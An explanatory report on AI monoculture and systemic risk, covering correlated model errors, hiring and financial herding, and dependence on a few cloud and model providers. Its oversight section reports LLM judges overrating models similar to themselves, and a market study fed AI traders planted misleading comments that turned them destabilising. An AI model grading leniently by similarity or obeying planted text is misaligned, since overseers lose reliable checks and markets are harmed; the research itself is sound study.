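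These comparisons measure average quality, but an ensemble that every hospital uses can still fail everywhere on the same day. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, a shared program that fails on 0.109% of days does as much expected damage as ten unrelated programs that each fail on 1% of days.

### Being turned away everywhere

Monoculture can also concentrate errors on particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to measure this effect, which they call outcome homogenization. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. For example, if three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three would wrongly refuse the same 0.1%. If the real figure is 2%, the ratio is 20.

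Bommasani and colleagues expected the ratio to rise when systems share components. They trained three models on US census data to predict whether a person had a job, had health insurance and earned above a certain level. Training all three on the same records generally raised the ratio compared with using different records from the same source. Error rates were almost identical either way, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares groups could miss people whom every system fails.

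Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions, failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the classifiers from learning quirks of that collection.

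Hedden and Raghavan reject the common claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When firms share a ranking, a person passed over by the first firm may be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm has already hired the favourite. Separate algorithms can also leave the same person out repeatedly. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the following year.

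This argument works for jobs, and roughly for college places and loans, because their number is more or less fixed. It doesn't work for decisions that apply a threshold to each person. If several agencies use the same model to decide who qualifies for disability support, wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for another, and a shared error can increase the number of people whom every agency turns away. Shared errors can have the same effect when banks close accounts after false fraud alerts. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which also differ in structure from hiring, to future research.

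### How often language models make the same mistake

Buying AI models from different companies gives little protection if the models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using existing results from two public leaderboards and a new set of résumé ratings.

When two AI models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both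 models in a pair were wrong there, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. The effect of accuracy was smaller on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

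Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how similar two models' mistakes are by comparing their observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. CAPA corrects for chance because accurate models often agree just by being right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Goel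 and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that more capable models were on average more similar to other developers' models.

Overlapping training is one likely reason that different AI models make the same errors. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models tend to represent information more similarly when their datasets or tasks overlap. However, models with similar internal representations may still make different errors.

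### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Unrelated models can share errors because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each scores 70%, so a baseline that uses only overall accuracy predicts that both will fail on 9% of questions. But both fail on about 15%, because most of their errors are on the hard questions.

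*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each answer option is to judge correctly. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared on Helm, and some pairs of models now seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of the same blind spot, the method classifies the question as hard and finds no excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, excess agreement was close to zero, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, some excess agreement remained, and the models seemed to cluster by developer and model family rather than by skill in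 particular subjects. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so analysts need to justify their baseline and check whether other baselines give the same result.

The cause of a shared error doesn't change the harm, but it does change the remedy. If ten hospitals misread the same scan, patients are equally badly off whether the scan is hard to read or the hospitals' models learned from the same data. A hospital can avoid errors that come from one developer's training by buying another developer's model, but that won't help with a scan that no model can read.

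### Shared errors in hiring and oversight

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 60 real résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. In one version, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job description, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would invite the same people. Some of the people left out may have been poor candidates, in which case excluding them was not an error.

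Limiting each firm to one hire changed the results, much as Hedden and Raghavan's argument suggests. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, 30 people are not hired, whichever method firms use. Hired applicants came closest to their first choice when all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

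Among the AI methods in the simulation, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, because this made them less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters scored highest. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random mix, but their greater accuracy mattered more. They date from 2024, and the balance between accuracy and diversity may be different for newer models.

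Shared errors also make it harder for AI systems to check one another. Developers often ask one model to grade another's answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In tests with nine judges, Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge, and a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, with 51% against the Qwen model's 41%. A company that relies on AI to catch AI errors therefore gets less protection than it would if the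 models' errors were independent.

### Do AI errors reach human forecasters?

People who consult similar models might also start making similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such models is about as useful as consulting 1.18 independent ones (Spiro puts it at about 1.3).

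This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Under this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they face the same outcomes. So when events are hard to predict, even forecasters who reason independently will have somewhat correlated errors.

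Spiro tested whether AI errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards both the truth and what the models would later predict. Once Spiro accounted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining influence of the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it gives little evidence either way. The human forecasts also came from Metaculus users, who are unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161. People with less experience may rely on AI more.

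The models may instead have learned human biases from their training data. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. If the models did learn these biases from people, asking an AI for a second opinion may confirm a mistake that people already make. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and it fell to −0.28 for questions that closed after the release, a change that could be due to chance.

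### What it takes to make errors independent

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically whether several firms that share a single dataset can still train models that rarely all fail the same person. It mainly covers yes-or-no decisions in which the training labels are correct. Its results depend on where the errors come from.

Some shared errors come from gaps in the training data. For example, if a group of qualified borrowers makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every lender that trains on such a sample may then reject the whole group, however many models they train. Cutting the chance of a missing group to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and doubling that to about 9,200 cuts it to 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data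 needed to keep the chance of all models failing a given person at or below γ does have to grow, but only in proportion to log(1/γ).

Other errors come from randomness in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Firms can then benefit from training several models on the same data with different random settings. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods that are pointwise replicable, which means that with the random settings held fixed, two different samples lead to the same decision about a given person with probability at least 1 − ρ (here ρ measures instability, not correlation). If a single model has a probability q below one half of failing that person, the chance that all k models do so is at most

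(2q + √ρ)^k

This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. For example, if q is 10% and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that five models all fail the person is at most 0.24%.

However, training methods this stable need a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data among firms in most cases. If three firms train on separate samples and each model has a 10% chance of failing a given person, the chance that all three fail that person is 0.1%. But each model learns from only part of the data, so it may be less accurate.

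Separate data helps less if the firms all start from the same foundation model. Suppose that, after further training, half of the available foundation models have an 18% chance of failing a particular person and the other half have a 2% chance. A firm that picks one at random then has a 10% chance of failing that person. If five firms pick independently, the chance that all five fail the person is 0.001%. If all five build on the same randomly chosen model, the chance is about 0.0094%, more than nine times as high. If the shared model has a blind spot that further training cannot remove, all five firms will fail that person however carefully they keep their data separate.

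## Herding among AI systems in financial markets

When a fund sells shares, it lowers their price, which can lead other holders to sell too. Herding can therefore turn a small shock into a large fall even if no trader has made an error, because each may be responding sensibly to a price that the others have pushed down.

### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose ten funds each hold €100 million of the same shares, paid for with €20 million of their own money and €80 million of debt. Their lenders let them hold at most €5 of shares for every €1 of their own money. Every €100 million of sales lowers the share price by 1%. Bad news then cuts the price by 2%.

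1. Each fund's shares are now worth €98 million, and its own money has shrunk to €18 million. It may hold only €90 million of shares, so it has to sell €8 million.
2. Together the ten funds sell €80 million, which lowers the price by another 0.8%.
3. This new loss forces them to sell about €29 million more, which lowers the price by a further 0.3%.
4. Later rounds get smaller, and the total fall comes to about 3.2%.

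At the start, each 1% fall in the price causes a further fall of r%, where

r = (L − 1) × H × k

Here L is the funds' ratio of assets to their own money, H is their total holdings, and k is the fraction by which each euro of sales lowers the price. In the example, r is 0.4. As with R in the branching model, the selling dies out if r is below 1. In a market half as deep, where €100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%, r is 0.8 and the same news cuts the price by about 6.5%. In the original market, if only five of the ten funds have debts and the others keep their shares, r is 0.2 and the price falls by about 2.5%.

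This loop can occur without AI, but AI could strengthen it by leading more funds to react in the same way or to sell before buyers have time to arrive. AI could also weaken the loop if AI traders buy when the price has fallen too far.

### Three crashes that ended quickly

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. One cause was portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds limited their losses by automatically selling more as prices fell. The strategy could protect a single fund, but many funds used it at once, and their combined selling pushed prices down further. The Dow regained more than half of that day's loss within two trading days, but didn't return to its previous peak until August 1989.

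In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days, probably because one large fund quickly sold its holdings and many others owned the same shares. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type. It lost almost 7% over three days and made up most of the loss on the fourth, so a fund that sold out on the third day missed the recovery.

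In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures, and high-frequency trading firms passed the contracts back and forth as prices dropped. The futures lost about 5% in less than five minutes before the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Most shares were back near their earlier prices within about twenty minutes.

These cases show that similar automated strategies can move prices far beyond what the news justifies, but they are poor evidence that herding causes lasting costs. Prices recovered because the companies behind the shares were worth about as much as before, and buyers eventually noticed. The costs last when a fall in prices ruins an institution that others depend on, as in 2008, when weakened banks cut their lending to the whole economy. Whether AI herding would do lasting damage therefore depends heavily on who has borrowed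 to buy the assets.

### Run or stay

Concern about AI herding predates ChatGPT. In 2020, Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Lily Bailey warned that widespread use of similar AI models in finance could create correlated weaknesses, as Kikuchi (2026) recounts in *The Innovation Tax*. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) formally modeled a similar concern in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*.

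In one account of herding, financial firms pursue profit on most days but put survival first in a crisis. When a shock hits, each trader can run, by selling or withdrawing money, or stay. Each has more reason to run if others run, which economists call strategic complementarity, because the first to leave gets the best price. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura sold late and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

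In the model, a crisis happens if the share of traders who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, and pays b only if there is no crisis. Suppose c is 40 and b is 100. A borderline trader thinks the share who run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance of no crisis is θ. Staying breaks even when 100θ = 40, so the threshold is 0.4. If θ is below that, traders run and the crisis happens.

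AI enters this model in three ways. Better private information leaves the threshold where it is but makes behaviour more uniform, so that almost everyone stays just above the threshold and almost everyone runs just below it. Common information, such as the same market data read by similar models, can make two outcomes possible at the same level of resilience, because traders may run simply because they all expect a run. Speed raises the threshold itself. If people who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI traders always succeed, and μ is the share of AI traders, the threshold is

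θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 if all the traders are people, 0.3 if half are AI systems, and 0.4 if all are AI systems. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would survive in the first market and fail in the other two.

The only feature of AI that this formula includes is its ability to exit the market reliably. Any technology that gave every trader a dependable exit would have the same effect, regardless of the traders' intelligence. The model also does not include time. Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that crises could shrink from days or weeks to minutes or hours is a reasonable extrapolation from fast trading, but they do not derive it. They expect AI to calm markets after small shocks, when staying or buying is the better choice, and to amplify large ones.

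They also argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well central banks and regulators use AI themselves. Danielsson adds that a private AI system is more likely to run if it expects no timely help. To add a central bank to the model, suppose that it gives 20 to traders who stay if a crisis happens. In the market where all traders are AI systems, staying then breaks even when 100θ + 20(1 − θ) = 40, so the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25. If traders see only a 50% chance that the money will arrive in time, the threshold is 0.33. The prospect of a rescue therefore does less to prevent a run when traders expect the authorities to be slow, although a dependable rescue may also encourage traders to take more risk beforehand.

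### Can fund holdings show the danger?

Meng and Chen (2026) estimate that AI adoption makes losses in extreme market events 18 to 54% larger. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, shares its main title with a separate report by Cecchetti and colleagues. In Meng and Chen's model, AI traders receive signals that share some noise, so their errors are correlated. The resulting price errors affect the real economy. For example, if AI traders are too pessimistic about a company, its share price falls and it finds borrowing harder, which makes the pessimism look justified. AI systems later learn from the new data.

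The model multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), where

r = φρβ/λ

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation of their signals, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to real values, and λ is price impact, the amount by which a given volume of orders moves the price. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35. Losses are multiplied by 1/(1 − r), so they grow by about 18 to 54%. This range does not come from measurements of crash losses with and without AI.

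The inputs to r are uncertain too. Meng and Chen infer φ, about 0.70, from the trend towards similar portfolios. They infer ρ, about 0.60, from returns that differ 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. They estimate β, about 0.28, from how long share prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value, and they concede that rational learning by investors would produce the same pattern. The product of these three numbers is about 0.12, so the range for r requires a λ between roughly 0.34 and 0.78. But λ is a price change per unit of orders, so its value depends on the unit used to count orders.

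A more serious problem is that Meng and Chen's use of λ contradicts their definition of it. They define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower λ should mean a deeper market, in which sales move prices less. Their equations show λ falling as AI adoption rises, yet they describe this as a loss of depth. They also divide by λ, which makes the feedback stronger when each sale moves the price less, the opposite of what happens in the fire-sale example above. Their main claim, that AI adoption erodes market depth, therefore does not follow from their definition.

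Large American investment managers report their holdings to the SEC every quarter. Meng and Chen collected 99.5 million reported positions from 10,957 managers for 2013 to 2024 and measured portfolio similarity on a scale from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (identical proportions). Among managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and 2022. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the COVID-19 crisis. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

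Portfolios can converge for reasons other than AI. Index funds grew in these years, and a few technology companies came to make up much more of the market. To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen used an instrumental variable, a quantity that should affect the outcome only through the cause under study. They multiplied the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio invested in the 50 most widely held securities by the average similarity of all other managers' portfolios. Neither part measures AI, and a manager who already owned popular shares could become more similar to others because those shares grew in value.

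In Meng and Chen's checks, the instrument still worked among managers with no passive investments, and versions based on words such as "blockchain" did not work. A second instrument, based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, produced a similar result. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair for the claim that AI made portfolios somewhat more alike. But the instrument tests only portfolio similarity, so it provides no evidence for the 18 to 54% range.

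Among institutions that use AI, returns differed from one another about as much in stressful quarters as in calm ones, while among other institutions the variance of these differences was 41% higher under stress. This fits shared signals better than forced selling by indebted funds, which would exit at different speeds. But the sample has few stressful quarters, and quarterly reports could entirely miss a crash like the one in 2010. Meng and Chen's minute-by-minute figures for past crashes come from their model, not from trading records.

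Kikuchi's evidence on banks is weaker. In data on 809 American financial institutions, banks had higher returns when banks of similar size mentioned generative AI in their filings. Kikuchi concludes from this that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". But the finding does not show that the banks' AI systems make similar decisions, let alone that they would sell at the same time.

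### When better models trade alike

Simulated markets allow more direct tests, because researchers can set the true value of an asset and watch what AI traders do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, corrective trading means buying. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a response to recent price trends or analysts' opinions, and is not necessarily a mistake.

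Seven language models responded to the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The analysis removed each model's response to the gap and compared the remaining, non-corrective behaviour across all 21 pairs of models. This behaviour was more strongly correlated in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Average ability and a shared developer together explained 47 to 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the ability test, but sharing a developer made no clear difference. By the variance formula from the previous section, about half of a single model's non-corrective variance would remain even with an unlimited number of such models.

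This result may overstate how much the models herd. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the result. Weak models also tend to answer erratically, which lowers their correlation with any other model. Two competent traders who respond sensibly to the same trend will also have correlated non-corrective behaviour. The correlation could therefore rise partly because better models read the scenarios more consistently.

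Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one AI model traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random, in varying proportions. The AI traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. In all three model families tested, a larger share of AI traders brought prices closer to the true value.

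With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value, called the tracking error, was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but had the largest error, which Ross and colleagues attribute to cautious trading. It placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so the price took longer to catch up.

The result reversed when the AI traders received misleading information. In every round, each trader read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the tracking error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with ordinary mixed commentary to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and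 68% for Gemini.

This shows that a lie told to every AI trader can turn a stabilising group into a destabilising one, but the size of the effect depends largely on the size of the lie. If the true value is 120 and a trader believes this figure is 25 to 30% too high, it will aim for a price between about 92 and 96. The AI traders were also following instructions, and a real fund might program its traders to ignore anonymous commentary or check it against other sources.

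Ross and colleagues ran each setting of the first market only five times and each setting of the second only three. They never mixed different AI models in one market, so the experiments do not test whether the correlation between models in the 64 scenarios leads to worse prices. Nobody in the simulation borrowed or had to sell, so it leaves out the feedback loop that makes fire sales dangerous. The claim that better models can create riskier markets therefore combines two separate findings, and no single experiment has tested the whole claim.

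### Experiments in which AI herded less than people

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI traders followed the crowd less than human professionals did. They repeated a 2009 experiment with four language models (two versions of Claude, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) in place of the original 32 participants from financial institutions in London.

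In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Traders act in turn. Each sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds by doing what most earlier traders did, regardless of the private signal.

In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so it always pays to follow one's own signal. The AI traders did so fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier traders can pay, but the AI traders still never herded.

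The AI systems avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one round, most earlier trades had been purchases and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 ignored those purchases and reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30. But the purchases implied that the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal, so buying was the right choice.

Banks that use AI to trade would probably try to correct this. In a 2026 version of the work, Hansen and Lee report the results of telling the AI traders when herding would be profitable. The table covers the second version of the experiment.

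| Share of decisions | People | AI | AI told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herding would have paid | 40% | 37% | 82% |
| Herded when it paid | 4% | 0% | 47% |

Expected profit per trade rose from 3.8 to about 15, so a firm would have a strong reason to give such instructions. Opportunities to herd also became more than twice as common, probably because each herding trade made the record of past trades more one-sided. The finding that AI herds less than people may therefore hold only for general-purpose models not tuned for profit.

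Another variation exposed a bias that the models had picked up from people. When a green signal meant good news and a red one bad news, the AI traders fully followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the traders bought on bad news or sold on good.

The economist Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a central-bank conference, questioned how well the experiment matches real markets. Almost all the information available to AI systems is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private signal for them. Liu also noted that the human results are old, and that finance professionals who help train AI models may have taught them not to herd.

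Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with the studies that warn of monoculture. They define herding narrowly, as ignoring private information to follow others, and do not address shared models. Their experiment gave traders separate signals, while Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same misleading comments. AI traders could act without copying one another and still all sell at once because they had read the same report.

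Other experiments have had mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and others in which AI traders kept prices near fundamental values, and work by Muntoni that found similar stability only under some settings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading research, describes simulated markets in which optimistic beliefs spread among up to 1,000 AI investors and produced bubbles. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Outside finance, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that models that judged line lengths perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers.

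AI traders may also act on shared beliefs more consistently than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that their trades were more closely linked to their expectations. This would help prices adjust when the beliefs are right but speed up a crash when they are wrong. The study also found that changing the traders' instructions could steady a simulated market, so the firms that write the instructions have some control over this behaviour.

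Hansen and Lee cite research by Cheng and others, who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' reliance on ChatGPT affects their trades and market outcomes. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI traders herd more when a market is already under stress. Such a test would need AI traders with debts, lenders who can demand repayment, and prices that fall as the traders sell.

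## Dependence on a few AI and cloud providers

Companies that buy different AI products can all have to stop work at the same time if those products run on the same cloud or foundation model and it fails. This shared risk is hard to see in advance because the companies may have no contract with the supplier they all depend on.

### The layers under an AI service

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts letters for patients going home. The software company built the application, but another company's foundation model writes the text. The model runs in data centres that its developer usually rents from a cloud provider. Those data centres contain specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Requests may also pass through a company such as Cloudflare, which directs traffic to websites and blocks attacks on them.

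Companies that compete at one layer often buy from the same supplier at the layer below. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, which already hosted OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, OpenAI's main host for years. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file crashed part of Cloudflare's network, and many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for about three hours, so they could not use one as a backup for the other.

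A few companies dominate most of these layers. Analysts commonly put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in 2025 at 80% or more. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Late that year Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, so the leading model provider can change quickly, but a change of leader does not make the market less concentrated. Thousands of companies sell applications, so that layer is much less concentrated.

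According to the business magazine Raconteur, minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium attribute concentration to "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. High fixed costs are probably one such characteristic. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so a large developer can spread the cost over more customers.

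Market share is a poor guide to how suddenly a failure would cause harm. If chip production stopped, existing data centres would keep running, and the shortage would grow over months. A cloud fault, however, can stop every application running on the affected service within seconds. Cloudflare does not appear in the market shares above, yet a fault in its systems disrupted two of the leading chatbots.

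### Two AI services on one cloud

A service with 99.9% availability is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre pays for two such AI services and can use either. If their faults are independent, both are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that both services run on one cloud host, which is also down for 0.1% of the time. The fraction of time in which the centre has neither service is

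h + (1 − h)u²

Here h is the fraction of time the host is down, and u is the fraction of time each service is down through its own faults. If both are 0.001, the centre is without both services for about 8.77 hours a year. One service alone would be unavailable for 17.5 hours, so paying for a second only halves the downtime. If each service had its own equally reliable host, the centre would be without both for about two minutes a year.

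Even a small shared part can greatly increase the time that an AI service and its backup are both down. If each service is down 0.1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime comes from a host they share, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year, about 100 times as long as if their faults were independent. An anonymous blog post, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), points out that customers have no reliable way to check whether two AI subscriptions depend on the same parts.

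### What the European Central Bank found

The European Central Bank (ECB) examined this kind of dependence in a special feature of its November 2026 review of financial stability. The feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), finds that AI can expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, if one bank used a model to score loan applications and another used the same model to detect fraud, an outage at the model's provider would stop both tasks.

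Weistroffer describes the financial sector as exposed to a few model and cloud providers, and also to companies outside finance whose businesses AI is changing. A bank that uses no AI itself could therefore lose money if its borrowers depend on a provider that fails. Eurostat reports that about one in five EU businesses used some form of AI by 2025.

The feature also cites Anthropic's data on Claude's website, where the share of task-oriented conversations that the company classed as automation rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. Outages disrupt automated tasks more because a worker whose AI assistant fails can often continue more slowly, while a task that AI does alone stops.

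There is better evidence that exposure exists than of how large it is. An indicator developed for the feature shows that a sizeable share of companies, mainly in information technology and finance, were exposed to AI-related opportunities and risks. Such exposure is much broader than dependence on a particular supplier, so the indicator cannot show how many banks would stop work if one cloud provider failed. The feature calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

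### Three large outages

The insured losses below are estimates by CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. They cover only what insurance would pay, which is usually much less than the total loss.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Three chatbots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Faulty security update | Fault in automated address system | Each company gave a different cause |
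| **Spread** | More than 8 million Windows machines | Services that relied on one Amazon region | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
| **Time to repair** | About 10 days for 99% of machines | 14.5 hours | Up to about 3.5 hours |
| **Insured loss** | $400 million to $1.5 billion | $38 million to $581 million | No known estimate |

CrowdStrike released its update on 19 July 2024 (*Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). The main flaw was that a new type of security check defined 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). When the update used the 21st input, the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million systems went into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

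CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair machines that could no longer start. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

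Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a fault that was harder to repair but left less work for customers. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services use. A hidden defect in the software that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses prevented other systems from finding the database (InfoQ, 2025). One copy of that software applied an outdated list of addresses, and another copy then deleted the list, leaving DynamoDB's main address in the region empty.

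AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the database errors lasted less than three hours, but the whole event lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. While the database was down, the system that launches new virtual servers lost track of many physical machines. When the database returned, that system had a backlog it could not clear until engineers limited new requests. The outage started in Northern Virginia, but it also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

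### Did the chatbots fail for the same reason?

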